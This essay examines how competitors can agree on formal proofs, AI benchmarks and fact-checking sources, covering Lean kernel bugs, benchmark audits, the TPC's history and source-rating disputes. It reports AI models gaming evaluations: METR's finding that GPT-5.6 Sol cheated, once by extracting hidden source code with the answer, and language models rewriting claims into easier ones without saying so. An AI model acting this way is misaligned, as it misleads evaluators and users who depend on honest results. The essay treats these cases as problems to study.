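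skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes at length from De Moura's postmortem, which explains how a false proof passed both the official kernel and an old version of nanoda. The official kernel skipped a type check on one part of certain data definitions. nanoda made that check but had an unrelated bug, a failure to verify a name elsewhere. The false proof's error was in the part the official kernel didn't check, in a form that the old nanoda accepted. Lean4Lean had inherited the official kernel's bug.

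On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported it. Lean's developers had a fix an hour later and released a new version the same day. nanoda's bug had been fixed about a week before Gopinathan's report, so a fully updated nanoda would have rejected the disproof. Comparator alone gave no protection, because this bug survived the export. In the release notes, Lean's developers urged anyone who might face malicious proofs to update both checkers (Lean, 2026).

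De Moura concluded that checking with an independent kernel still works, since the false proof needed two distinct bugs. This is fair but weaker than his earlier claim. An exploit of one kernel fails against another only until someone finds a second bug that can be combined with the first, and attackers can learn from a published fix what to try on anyone who hasn't updated. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that his AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed Lean's fix, suggested that strong models capable of finding the kernel bug had recently become available. In either case, a party that updates slowly is vulnerable to attack.

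Premise 2 of the relocation claim was that a check removes the need to trust the producer. For at least three days in July, that wasn't true for anyone who relied on the official kernel alone. A disproof of a famous conjecture attracts attention, but if a producer had used the same bug to prove a routine lemma about crane schedules, the other side would have had little reason to doubt it.

### Repairs, and a smaller kernel

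The July bugs led to a broader clean-up. The Lean release notes for 10 August list twelve changes to make the kernel sounder or more robust. Five of them fix soundness bugs, including the two from July. Two of the five bugs could have affected someone who used comparator without a second checker such as nanoda. Most of the remaining changes add checks as a precaution. Lean's developers also promised to invest in more testing and more independent kernels. Mario Carneiro, who wrote Lean4Lean, and his collaborators are working to prove parts of the kernel correct and have already found one soundness bug that way.

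Fixing a bug in the checker doesn't undo agreements that relied on an earlier check, but after each update rivals can recheck every proof they have accepted. They should decide in advance what happens if an old proof then fails. Tampering with the download of an update may also be easier than finding a bug in the kernel. It would help if each side built its checker from the published source code and confirmed that the other had used the same version.

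Lawrence Paulson, one of the creators of Isabelle, thinks Lean's design is part of the problem. In his Machine Logic post *Why is it all in the kernel?*, he argues that systems like Lean put too much into the kernel, though he admits that Isabelle has also had soundness bugs and that somebody might find a monstrous new one tomorrow. The July bug in Lean's official kernel was in the code that handles new kinds of data, such as certain trees. In a system with a simpler kernel, code outside the kernel builds these kinds of data out of more basic logic. If that code makes a mistake, the kernel rejects the result, so a bug that could have made the system accept an invalid proof only makes it reject a valid one.

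The kernel of HOL Light, a proof assistant in the LCF tradition, is about 500 lines long. Lean's kernel is much larger, partly because Lean users want to run functions inside their proofs and to save and share those proofs. If the kernel had to spell out every computation in basic logic, saved proofs could become enormous.

Paulson's argument seems stronger for rivals than for most users, because hostile parties should each be able to read the whole kernel, while a mathematician who trusts Lean's developers may never read it. A 500-line kernel can be read in an afternoon. However, Lean has many more checkers to choose from, and the AI-made proofs of Fermat's theorem and the Navier–Stokes result are in Lean. Rivals with a lot at stake could ask the producer for a proof in a system with a small kernel, but they would have to pay for the extra work.

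### A false proof that the kernel didn't cause

Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (September 2026) presents a few lines of Lean that appear to prove the same theorem as Anthropic's 13 million lines, with the blue check marks that Lean shows next to an accepted proof. The security firm found the trick while using GPT-5.6 to review code.

The error was in compiled code, not in the kernel. Lean has an option that settles a claim by compiling and running code, which is much faster than having the kernel do the computation. The compiled version of one function, which extracts part of a text, didn't match the function's mathematical definition. When the starting position was extremely distant, the definition gave an empty string but the compiled code returned the whole text. Together, the two results proved that an empty string wasn't empty, and Fermat's theorem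 followed from that contradiction.

Lean's developers merged a fix for the more dangerous half of the bug about three hours after the report, and the rest took five days. Even before the fixes, a careful reader could have seen that the proof used compiled code, because doing so adds an extra axiom to a theorem, and Lean listed it next to the usual three. Rivals who had agreed to allow only those three would have rejected the proof without knowing that the bug existed.

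### Agreeing on what to prove

None of these bugs matters if the statement is wrong to begin with. Suppose two firms share a bank account and agree that neither may overdraw it. The first firm supplies the payment software, along with a Lean proof that

b − w ≥ 0

for every balance b and every withdrawal w. The second firm reads this as a guarantee that the account can't go below zero. But if b and w are natural numbers, Lean's subtraction stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. The statement is then true whatever the software does, and the software may happily pay out 5 from a balance of 3. If b and w are integers, 3 − 5 is −2 and the statement is false, so the first firm couldn't have proved it. The firms should have asked for a proof that the software pays out w only when w ≤ b.

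A second kernel would not help, because every checker in the Arena could correctly accept the useless version. Someone on each side has to read the statement and know what the minus sign means in Lean.

AI systems can make this worse. *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, a discussion on a system safety mailing list, describes language models that rewrite a claim into something easier to prove without showing that the two are equivalent. Comparator prevents this if the parties have already agreed on the exact statement, because it rejects proofs of any other statement. It can't check whether that statement is the one they wanted.

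Lean users have dealt before with outsiders who claim to have solved famous problems. In July 2025 some of them examined a supposed Lean proof of the Collatz conjecture. It relied on a library file that seemed never to have existed. After they fixed this, Lean reported 32 errors, and an early step required 2 ≤ 3/2. Whoever posted the proof had evidently never run it. A year later, the false disproof of the same conjecture passed two kernels, so checking that a file runs without errors is now a weak way to screen such claims.

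The usual standard for such claims is stricter: a reader should be able to find the main theorem, compare it with a reference version of the problem, rerun the proof and confirm that it uses no unexpected axioms. Tools can do all of this, but they can't judge whether the reference version states the problem correctly. People have to check that by reading the statement and tracing each unfamiliar term to its definition.

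How much work this takes depends on the problem. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line: if n is greater than 2, no positive whole numbers x, y and z satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ. A reader can ignore the other 13 million lines but has to notice if the word "positive" is missing, since 0ⁿ + 1ⁿ = 1ⁿ would then be a counterexample. A statement about the Navier–Stokes equations needs definitions of a fluid, a force and a smooth solution, and a subtle change to any of them could make the problem much easier.

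A shared library helps rivals agree on definitions. If Mathlib already defined a term before the dispute began, neither side wrote the definition to win. The parties then argue mostly about the few new terms, which they can test on examples. Each side can list cases whose answers it considers obvious and ask for a proof that the definition gives those answers, and a side that refuses such a test should explain why. In the bank example, the second firm could have asked what happens when someone tries to withdraw 5 from a balance of 3.

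### What the proof leaves out

A correct statement can cover less than people assume. In April 2026, kirancodes.me's *log who watches the watchers* reported two bugs in and around a file-compression library whose developers had used Lean to prove parts of it correct. Neither bug was in the proven code. One allowed a specially made file to crash the program, in a part that nobody had written a specification for. The other was in Lean's runtime, where a malformed 156-byte file could cause a write past the end of allocated memory. Every version of Lean 4 up to then had this flaw.

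This doesn't cast doubt on the library's proofs. The runtime bug wasn't in the kernel, so it gave nobody a new way to prove a false theorem. But a company that bought the library because it was "verified" would probably have expected it to survive a bad file. A rival producer could exploit this gap between the theorem and the working system by proving every property the other side asked for and hiding a weakness in a part nobody had thought to mention.

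One way to find such gaps is to pay strangers to look for them. Paradigm, a cryptocurrency investment firm, runs a public contest around a Lean model of how the Ethereum blockchain executes programs. Contestants submit a program and say which function to call. The organisers' software runs it twice, once with the real compiler and Ethereum's execution engine and once with the Lean model. If the results differ, the contestant has found a mistake in the model, and any theorem that depended on that part may not hold for the real system. Contestants don't write the comparison code, so they have less opportunity to rig it.

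Rivals could run a similar contest, with prize money from both sides, before either relies on a proof. It would only work where there is a real system to compare the model with. If they want to prove that a division of profits is fair, or that an AI model is safe, they have no such system to test the definition against and would have to argue about the definition themselves.

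## How can competitors agree on a test?

To find out which of two computers handles bank transactions faster, or which of two AI models writes better software, buyers run both on the same test, because nobody can prove the answer. This gives the sellers a reason to argue about the test.

Suppose two companies sell translation software and a hospital plans to buy whichever does better. Someone has to choose the tasks, the running environment, the permitted aids and the scoring, and each choice can favour one company. If most of the sample texts are discharge letters, the company that trained on discharge letters has an advantage. A limit of two seconds per sentence favours a small, fast model. Allowing a medical dictionary helps a model that translates medical terms poorly without one. If every mistake counts the same, a model that makes few mistakes but sometimes gets a dose wrong beats one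 that makes many harmless slips. These choices can skew the result even if neither company cheats, because each can sincerely argue for the ones that suit it.

### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions. A player has to work out the rules and the aim by trying things, and scores higher by using fewer moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two results from September 2026 for the same model on the same hidden games. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own memory features.

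With the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness also keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, and condenses the earlier part of a long game instead of dropping it. These differences in memory affected the score more than the reasoning effort setting did. Astra still scored 96.7% with OpenAI's memory features on and reasoning effort set to "none".

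According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But Sol had used the standard harness, so the fair comparison was with Astra's 62.7% on that harness.

OpenAI had objected to the standard harness in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every move and, in long games, also discarded its oldest moves. Changing both settings raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI was arguing for a higher score for its own product, but its objection was reasonable because it trains and sells its models with those settings on.

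ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the test, also had a reason for its rule, which was to measure the model and not the ingenuity of the people who build software around it. The Decoder, a news site, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-built harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. This result is a strong argument against harnesses built for particular games, but a weaker one against OpenAI's settings, which contain no knowledge of any game.

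ARC Prize now publishes both scores with labels. That seems right to me, because a buyer may want to know how a model performs as sold, while a researcher may want to compare models with identical equipment. Competitors who need a single winner would still have to choose which score to use.

Competitors would also want the tester to follow its own rules. ARC Prize's testing policy caps each run on the hidden games at $10,000, but every Astra run in its results cost more than $17,000. There may be a good reason, but a competitor whose own run had stopped at the cap would want ARC Prize to explain it.

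### When a model breaks the rules

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would need to do it. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same agent software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

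The estimate depended on how METR scored these attempts:

- Counting them as failures gave 11.3 hours.
- Discarding them gave about 71 hours.
- Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

None of these rules is obviously right. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability, while counting it as a success may overstate it. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, and the uncertainty range ran from 13 to 11,400 hours.

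The choice of how to count cheating also changes the ranking. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the 11.3-hour result roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, another Anthropic model. At 270 hours, Sol would be far ahead of both. METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it didn't consider any of the three figures robust. If competitors agree on a rule before the test, they at least know which figure to use, even if it turns out to be a poor measure.

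Competitors should also settle who can stop the tester from publishing. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its post. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Who checks the test?

SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix problems taken from public software projects. It checks the model's fix by running tests that came with the developers' own fix. In 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of these problems and kept 500, which it published as SWE-bench Verified. AI companies then routinely quoted scores on it when they released models.

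OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the 500. Reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or 82 problems. In one case, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", which the task description never mentioned, so a model could fix the problem and still fail. If nobody could solve those 82 problems, the highest possible score would be

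(500 − 82) / 500 ≈ 84%.

The best model had already reached 80.9%.

Models could get past some of these flaws by remembering the answer. OpenAI found that one of its own models, one of Anthropic's and one of Google's could reproduce details of some problems or fixes, in some cases word for word. A higher score could therefore mean a model had seen more of the test.

OpenAI had an interest in the outcome, since it had chosen the 500 problems and its models competed on them. It also used its own model to question its competitors' models. The finding is more believable because it counted against OpenAI's earlier work and its own model. But the audit covered only problems that o3, an older OpenAI model, had often failed, so it was much more likely to find false rejections than false acceptances. Tests that accept bad code would mostly belong to problems o3 had passed.

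OpenAI recommended that people switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder test from the data company Scale AI. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, describes running every model on it with the same setup to make the comparison fair. But using the same setup doesn't fix faulty tasks, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a later audit of the 731 public tasks found many of them. An AI-assisted review flagged 27.4% of the tasks as broken, and a separate group of engineers flagged 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

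By then the best score was 80.3%. If only 70% of the tasks were sound, the leading model must have passed a number of broken tasks equal to at least 10% of the total. Some of the broken tasks had tests too weak to catch an incomplete fix. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied fixes from the projects' histories.

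OpenAI again had a commercial interest, this time in another company's test. Competitors could reduce that problem by paying jointly for an audit and having the auditors examine a random sample of passes as well as failures.

### How computer makers ended their benchmark war

In the 1980s, companies that sold computers for cash machines and shop tills advertised their speed on a test called TP1. The test left out the network and the time users take to respond, and nobody supervised how companies ran it. In 1985 the computer scientist Jim Gray and 24 others proposed a more realistic test, DebitCredit, but companies dropped the requirements that slowed their machines and kept advertising their speed.

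Shanley (1998), in *Origins of the TPC and the first 10 years*, recounts how this hurt the companies themselves, because nobody believed their figures. In August 1988 the industry analyst Omri Serlin persuaded eight of them to found the Transaction Processing Performance Council, or TPC. Shanley worked for the council, so his history is an insider's account, but he is open about its failures. The members added rules as they discovered what the earlier ones had missed:

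1. *A common specification (1989).* The council's first test, TPC-A, specified what a system had to do but not which hardware or software it had to use. For example, 90% of transactions had to finish within two seconds.
2. *Full disclosure.* Each company had to publish a report of its test data, which competitors could read.
3. *Challenges (1990–91).* Competitors complained about each other's reports as soon as they appeared, but the council had no way to rule on the complaints. It gave a technical board the job of investigating them. The full council then voted, and a seriously non-compliant result came off the official list.
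4. *Advertising rules (1991).* Companies had to describe their results accurately, and the council could fine them for major violations.
5. *Certified auditors (1993).* An auditor had to approve each result before the company could submit or publicise it.

The auditors came in after a dispute about Oracle. In April 1993 the Standish Group, a consulting firm, accused Oracle of adding an option to its database solely to raise its TPC-A score. Oracle answered that it had followed the written rules, and Shanley grants that it had some justification. The council never ruled on the accusation, but it banned features whose main purpose was to improve a test result without helping real customers. Oracle withdrew its results rather than test its option against the new rule, but it remained a member.

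Members also disagreed about what to measure. Companies that sold servers or database software wanted a test without the network and terminals, while others argued that leaving them out would make systems look faster and cheaper than they were. The council published both kinds of test, much as ARC Prize now reports results for two harnesses. Buyers never accepted the stripped-down test, TPC-B, as widely as the fuller one.

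These rules made it hard to invent a result or hide how a company had obtained it. Shanley says the auditors stopped most bad results before publication, but they didn't stop misleading advertising, a problem he says persists, as crime does. Companies also learned how to do well on the test. The top TPC-A score rose from 33 transactions a second to 3,692, more than 110 times as many, and Shanley thinks real performance gains can't account for the whole rise.

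Agreeing on the test was nevertheless easier than agreeing on whose computer was fastest. The companies had a published proposal to start from, and they finished TPC-A fifteen months after founding the council. They were also writing rules for products they hadn't built yet, so they would have found it hard to predict which rules would favour them in ten years. The council's experience is evidence against the relocation claim, but its members all needed buyers to believe their results. A company that benefited from confusion would have had less reason to join.

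The arrangement lasted at least twenty years. Buggert, Nambiar and colleagues (2009) looked back on that period in *The Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC)*, and the presenters included employees of Unisys, HP, Dell and Oracle.

Companies still had to trust the council's judgement, however. The council has to decide whether a feature mainly serves customers or mainly serves the test, and those who vote on a challenge compete with the company they are judging. Full disclosure helps because outsiders can see the evidence behind a bad decision, but the voters still have an interest in the result.

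In MLPerf, a set of tests of how fast computers train and run AI models, companies submit their results and code by a common deadline, and the other submitters can examine them and object before publication. In the TPC's system, an auditor checks results before publication and competitors challenge them afterwards. Letting competitors object before publication protects a company from losing sales to a false result while its complaint is pending. But every reviewer has a result in the same round and may gain by delaying someone else's. Reviewers are probably less likely to raise frivolous objections because their own work is also open to objection.

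MLPerf also has two divisions. Companies in the closed division all run an equivalent version of the same model, while those in the open division can change the model. For training tests, a company may adopt a competitor's better training settings during the review and resubmit, so that the result depends more on the machines. But like the TPC, MLPerf can't make a company enter a test it expects to lose.

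### Hidden questions

MLPerf and the TPC can publish their tasks because they measure speed, and a computer still has to run the tasks even if its maker knows them in advance. But anyone who has seen the answers to a maths exam can repeat them, so test makers hide the questions. This also stops a suspicious competitor from checking that the questions are fair.

FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, led to a dispute over this. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about 25% of the problems, while earlier models had solved less than 2%, according to Fortune (2025). It then emerged that OpenAI had paid for the test.

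Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms between Epoch and OpenAI. OpenAI owned the 300 core problems and could see the problems and their solutions, except for 50 solutions that Epoch planned to withhold. Epoch could test any company's model, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to another company. Epoch had also needed permission to disclose who was paying for the benchmark, and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know.

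The online post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* made the complaint public. Epoch replied that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems. According to The Decoder, Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed o3's score was accurate but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it before running its own test on the withheld set.

If Google had doubted the score, it couldn't have read the problems or checked what OpenAI trained on, so it would have had to rely on a promise between two other organisations. OpenAI could also have gained an advantage without breaking that promise, since knowing what kinds of problems are on a test helps a company decide what else to train its models on.

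Romer objected in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that OpenAI would see the questions even in the withheld set. This is a serious weakness because a company with the questions can pay mathematicians to answer them. For Tier 4, a later set of 48 harder problems, Epoch withheld both the questions and the solutions for 20.

This split gives a rough check on whether access helped. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems at least once over two runs. These were 5 of the 20 problems withheld from OpenAI (25%) and 3 of the 28 it could see (11%). The results show no sign of an unfair advantage, but with only eight solved problems, a small one could easily go unnoticed.

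Withheld questions don't stay hidden for long. Companies rarely hand over their model weights, so testers have to send the questions to the companies' computers. ARC Prize makes companies promise not to keep the questions, but it admits that some may leak, so it calls this set of questions "semi-private". It also replaces its tests about once a year.

Secrecy protects mistakes too. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* listed 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones. Out of the original 350, that is

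(135 + 12) / 350 = 42%.

Outsiders could examine the flawed tasks in SWE-bench because they were public. Here, most competitors had no way of finding the errors.

### Committing to the questions

The test's owner can publish a hash of each question and answer before the test, the same kind of fingerprint that the inspector receives in the data-centre scheme. This is called a *cryptographic commitment*. After the test, the owner reveals them and anyone can recompute the hashes. If the owner changed an answer to help a favoured company, its hash won't match the published one.

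The owner should add a long random string to each question before hashing it and reveal the string afterwards. Otherwise a company that had the questions but not the answers could try every plausible answer until one matched the hash. If the answer were a whole number below a thousand, this would take a fraction of a second.

A commitment wouldn't have settled the FrontierMath dispute, because the complaint was that OpenAI could see the problems, not that Epoch might change them. A commitment also doesn't show that the questions are good, and the test's owner could still favour one competitor by discarding questions as "broken" after seeing who failed them. Epoch had good reason to remove 12 problems, but competitors should have people who don't know the scores make such decisions.

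Separate hashes do allow a useful check on quality. Before the test, the competitors can pick some questions at random, have the owner reveal them, and leave them out of the scoring. If 42% of the questions are flawed, the chance that a random ten include at least one bad one is about

1 − 0.58¹⁰ ≈ 99.6%.

The reviewers would have to recognise the flaw, which is difficult in research mathematics. Experts had vetted the FrontierMath problems in the first place.

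### Letting each side write half

If two companies each write half the questions, neither has to trust the other's choice of topics. Suppose each company's model gets full marks on its own half, because the company trained it on the answers. On the other half, the first company's model scores 60% and the second's 50%. Their totals are

½ × 100 + ½ × 60 = 80%

½ × 100 + ½ × 50 = 75%.

The better model still wins, even though both companies cheated on their own half. But the second company could write questions so obscure that the first company's model scores only 20% on them. The first company's total then falls to 60%, and its model loses. Both companies have an incentive to do this, so the test may end up full of questions that no customer cares about.

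Competitors could require every question to pass a trial with neutral people. ARC Prize similarly tests its games on members of the public and keeps the difficulty within human reach. Dividing the writing among more companies would also help. If ten companies each write a tenth of the questions, one company's unfair questions can lower a competitor's score by at most ten percentage points, though several companies working together could lower it further.

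Each side should also have to freeze its model before it sees the other's questions. It could publish a hash of the model's weights, but someone would then have to confirm that the weights of the tested model match that hash.

### Publishing the questions after use

If the owner publishes all the questions, answers and marking after the test, every competitor can look for mistakes. This especially suits hosted models, since the questions may have leaked during the test anyway. But the owner needs new questions each time, and good ones are expensive, so the tests tend to be short.

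First Proof, a maths test built on previously unseen problems, is too short to measure ability precisely. Castelvecchi (2026), in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, reports a top AI score of 6 out of 10. A model that could solve 60% of such problems in the long run might easily score from 4 to 8 on a test of that length. Two competitors whose scores differed by one or two points would therefore learn little about which model was better.

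Publication also comes too late to prevent a bad decision. If the hospital has already signed a contract when the losing company finds three faulty questions, the parties need to know whether the result stands. They could agree in advance to delay the contract for a month, remove any question that neutral reviewers find faulty, and rescore the rest.

For the hospital, I would use all three remedies, but I wouldn't let the two companies choose the subject matter. The hospital could supply a random sample of its own recent letters, with the patients' names removed. Neither company could have trained on them, and they are the letters the hospital needs translated.

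## Can opposed sides agree on which sources count?

Proofs and benchmarks are little use when two sides disagree about what happened, such as whether burglary fell last year or whether a minister promised money. People usually look such things up, and AI systems now do much of the searching for them. The answers depend on which documents the systems search, and opposed sides tend to want different ones included.

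### Looking up a claim

An automatic fact-checker works in three steps:

1. It retrieves passages that seem to bear on the claim.
2. It judges whether each passage supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither.
3. It combines these judgements into a verdict.

*FEVER* (Thorne and colleagues, 2018) introduced a dataset of 185,445 claims for training and testing such systems. People wrote the claims by altering sentences from Wikipedia. Annotators then checked each claim against a saved copy of Wikipedia and labelled it "supported", "refuted" or "not enough info". They did not know which sentence the claim came from (*WikiCheck*, 2021).

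"Supported" therefore means supported by that copy of Wikipedia. If an article was wrong when it was saved, a system has to repeat the error to be scored as correct. But everyone who uses FEVER checks against the same text, so two people who dispute a verdict can look at the same sentence.

Finding that sentence was hard in 2018. Thorne and colleagues' best system was 31.87% accurate, partly because it had to find the right evidence as well as the right label. The annotators had missed some evidence too. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (2018) reports that competing systems retrieved passages that weren't in the dataset, and that the organisers had to assess these and add the useful ones. Even with a fixed corpus, a "not enough info" label can mean that nobody found the right page.

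Newer fact-checkers often search the live web. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) gives the instructions for an AI system that writes notes on misleading posts on X. The system first reads the replies and checks whether the account is a parody. Then it searches the web and X for sources that confirm or refute the post, and returns nothing if it can't find enough evidence. Its sources are whatever the search finds that day, so a sceptic who repeats the check a week later may get different pages and a different verdict.

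### One claim, two corpora

Suppose a mayor runs for re-election on the claim that burglary fell last year in her city of 200,000 households. Her campaign trusts the police figures, while her opponent trusts a university survey that asks households whether anyone broke in. Both campaigns use the same AI fact-checker with the same instructions, but each supplies its own sources.

- *The mayor's corpus.* The police recorded 2,500 burglaries the year before and 2,300 last year, a fall of 8%. The verdict is "supported".
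- *The opponent's corpus.* The share of households with a break-in rose from 2.0% to 2.5%. The verdict is "refuted".

The fact-checker made no mistake in either case, and both sources may be right. The survey implies that 4,000 households had a break-in the year before and 5,000 had one last year. If each had only one, the share of burglaries that the police recorded fell from

2,500 / 4,000 = 62.5%

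to

2,300 / 5,000 = 46%.

Perhaps people stopped bothering to call the police. A fact-checker with both sources might work this out, but neither campaign gave it both.

Real fact-checkers also differ, though it is harder to tell why. *Althea* (2026) compares its own fact-checking tool, also called Althea, with four general-purpose tools on ten claims. Althea and ChatGPT got all ten right, Google AI Mode missed one, and Perplexity and Google Search missed two each. Ten claims are too few to rank the tools. The tools also weigh evidence differently, so the results don't show how much the choice of sources matters. A better test would keep the model fixed and change only the corpus, as the two campaigns did.

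### How Wikipedia's editors rate sources

To share a corpus, the campaigns would need a rule for admitting sources. Wikipedia's editors have such a rule, and since 2018 they have kept a list of the sources they argue about most. Wikipedia's *Reliable sources/Perennial sources* explains the ratings:

- *Generally reliable* sources have a reputation for checking facts and correcting errors.
- *Marginal* sources are those on which editors disagree, or which they trust only in some circumstances.
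- *Generally unreliable* sources should normally stay out, though editors may still use them for uncontroversial facts about the sources themselves.
- *Deprecated* sources are generally prohibited, and an editor who tries to cite one may see a warning.
- *Blacklisted* sources are ones whose links the software blocks, usually because someone has spammed them.

Anyone who edits Wikipedia can raise or discuss a source on a public noticeboard. For a more formal decision, editors hold a *request for comment*, an open discussion that ends with a written statement of the consensus. A source normally gets onto the list after one uninterrupted request for comment or two significant discussions. A discussion can count as significant if as few as two people comment, so some ratings may reflect very few opinions.

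Editors can reopen a decision if they have new evidence or a new argument, or if the source has changed. Only a newer request for comment can overturn an older one that is still current, and editors treat repeated attempts soon after a clear decision as disruptive. If nobody has discussed a source for four calendar years, the list marks the discussion as stale but keeps the rating.

These procedures sometimes protect an unpopular source. In 2019 editors deprecated a group of outlets associated with Russian disinformation, including the television channel 112 Ukraine. A year later someone pointed out that nobody had discussed that channel by name. Editors took the channel off the blacklist but still considered it generally unreliable.

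Ratings also change. Wikipedia editors considered Fox News generally reliable in 2010, but downgraded its coverage of politics and science in 2020 and again later. In 2024, about 120 editors spent two months discussing the Anti-Defamation League, a Jewish civil rights group. They rated it generally unreliable on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict but kept it as a source on other topics. More than 40 Jewish organisations objected. The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, replied that it doesn't intervene in such decisions.

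Defenders of the list point out that anyone can read the arguments behind a rating. Critics answer that the editors are unvetted volunteers, and conservative groups call the list a blacklist of conservative outlets. Opposed parties also have no guarantee of representation, because whichever editors take part decide the ratings. The political scientist Sverrir Steinsson describes how editors more sympathetic to conspiracy theories, pseudoscience and conservatism grew discontented with the treatment of sources, and some left. The remaining editors can agree more easily, but their agreement is weaker evidence that people outside Wikipedia would accept the result.

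Other communities reach other results. The Persian edition of Wikipedia relies heavily on Iranian state media, several of which the English edition deprecates.

### A rival encyclopedia

Elon Musk has long accused Wikipedia of left-wing bias. In response, his company xAI launched a competitor, Grokipedia, in October 2025, with articles written by its AI model, Grok. Grokipedia's supporters argue that a small group of like-minded Wikipedia editors shuts out legitimate sources, and that an AI system can read more widely.

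*What did Elon change?* (2025) compares the sources that Wikipedia and Grokipedia cite. About 0.6% of Wikipedia's articles cite at least one source that Wikipedia has blacklisted, compared with 5.5% of Grokipedia's. Grokipedia cites more sources of every kind, perhaps because its articles are longer, but length alone is unlikely to explain the difference. If every citation had the same small chance of being to a blacklisted source, Grokipedia's articles would need about nine times as many citations each to produce this difference. The comparison may understate the difference, because it includes articles that Grokipedia adapted from Wikipedia.

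The study uses Wikipedia's own blacklist, though, so Wikipedia is likely to do better, and somebody who thinks the blacklist is biased may count citations to blacklisted sites in Grokipedia's favour. Those sites include Infowars, known for conspiracy theories, but also the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and The Points Guy, a travel site. The study also uses outside ratings of websites, and Grokipedia cites more low-rated sites by those ratings too. This partly answers the objection, but a sceptic would then ask who made the outside ratings.

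The two encyclopedias also handle complaints differently. A conservative who wants Wikipedia to rate a newspaper higher can argue the case in public, but will probably lose. xAI controls the model that writes Grokipedia's articles, so everyone else depends on a single company. Wikipedia's editors have deprecated Grokipedia as a source, so each side now has an encyclopedia that the other won't cite.

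### When the rater becomes a party

NewsGuard, a company that the journalist Steven Brill and the former *Wall Street Journal* publisher Gordon Crovitz started in 2018, rates news sites from 0 to 100. It uses nine published criteria and sells its ratings to advertisers, consumers and AI developers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Drops NewsGuard Probe After Yearlong Dispute* (2026). NewsGuard gave the website of Newsmax, a television network friendly to Donald Trump, a score of 20. In WTOP News' *A media-rating company says a Trump agency is threatening its livelihood* (2026), NewsGuard says the site severely violates basic standards of journalism. A Newsmax spokesman replies that Brill is a Democratic activist who set up the company to deprive conservative media of advertising.

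Truthdig's *Trump’s FTC Wages War on Media Criticism* relays some scores that the *Wall Street Journal* cited as evidence that the ratings don't simply follow ideology. They look odd beside Wikipedia's ratings. (MS NOW is the channel formerly called MSNBC.)

| Outlet | NewsGuard score | Wikipedia's rating |
|---|---|---|
| National Review | 92.5 | Marginal |
| CNN | 80 | Generally reliable |
| Fox News | 69.5 | Generally unreliable on politics and science |
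| MS NOW | 49.5 | Generally reliable |
| Newsmax | 20 | Deprecated |

A political fact-checker that used every outlet NewsGuard scores above 60 would read Fox News and ignore MS NOW. One that used only the outlets Wikipedia calls generally reliable would do the opposite. Two published sets of standards can therefore lead to very different corpora, though five scores can't show whether NewsGuard is fair across the more than 35,000 publishers it rates.

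In May 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) demanded documents from NewsGuard and 16 other organisations. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, explains in *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand* that the FTC was investigating whether advertisers and advertising agencies had illegally agreed to use shared lists of unsuitable publishers. Under this theory, NewsGuard may publish any rating, but competing agencies may not use its ratings to organise a boycott.

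NewsGuard (2026) sued the FTC in February, arguing that the agency was punishing it for its opinions and that the government has no business correcting the balance of private speech. It also objected to a condition the FTC had placed on the merger of two advertising groups, Omnicom and Interpublic. MediaPost's *FTC Gives Final Omnicom/IPG Approval, Imposes Ideological Restrictions* reports that the merged company may not use lists that distinguish between publishers unless a particular client expressly asks for one. R Street Institute's *A First Amendment Win*, which sides with NewsGuard, adds that this restriction was not in the FTC's first draft and appeared after Newsmax filed a 14-page comment.

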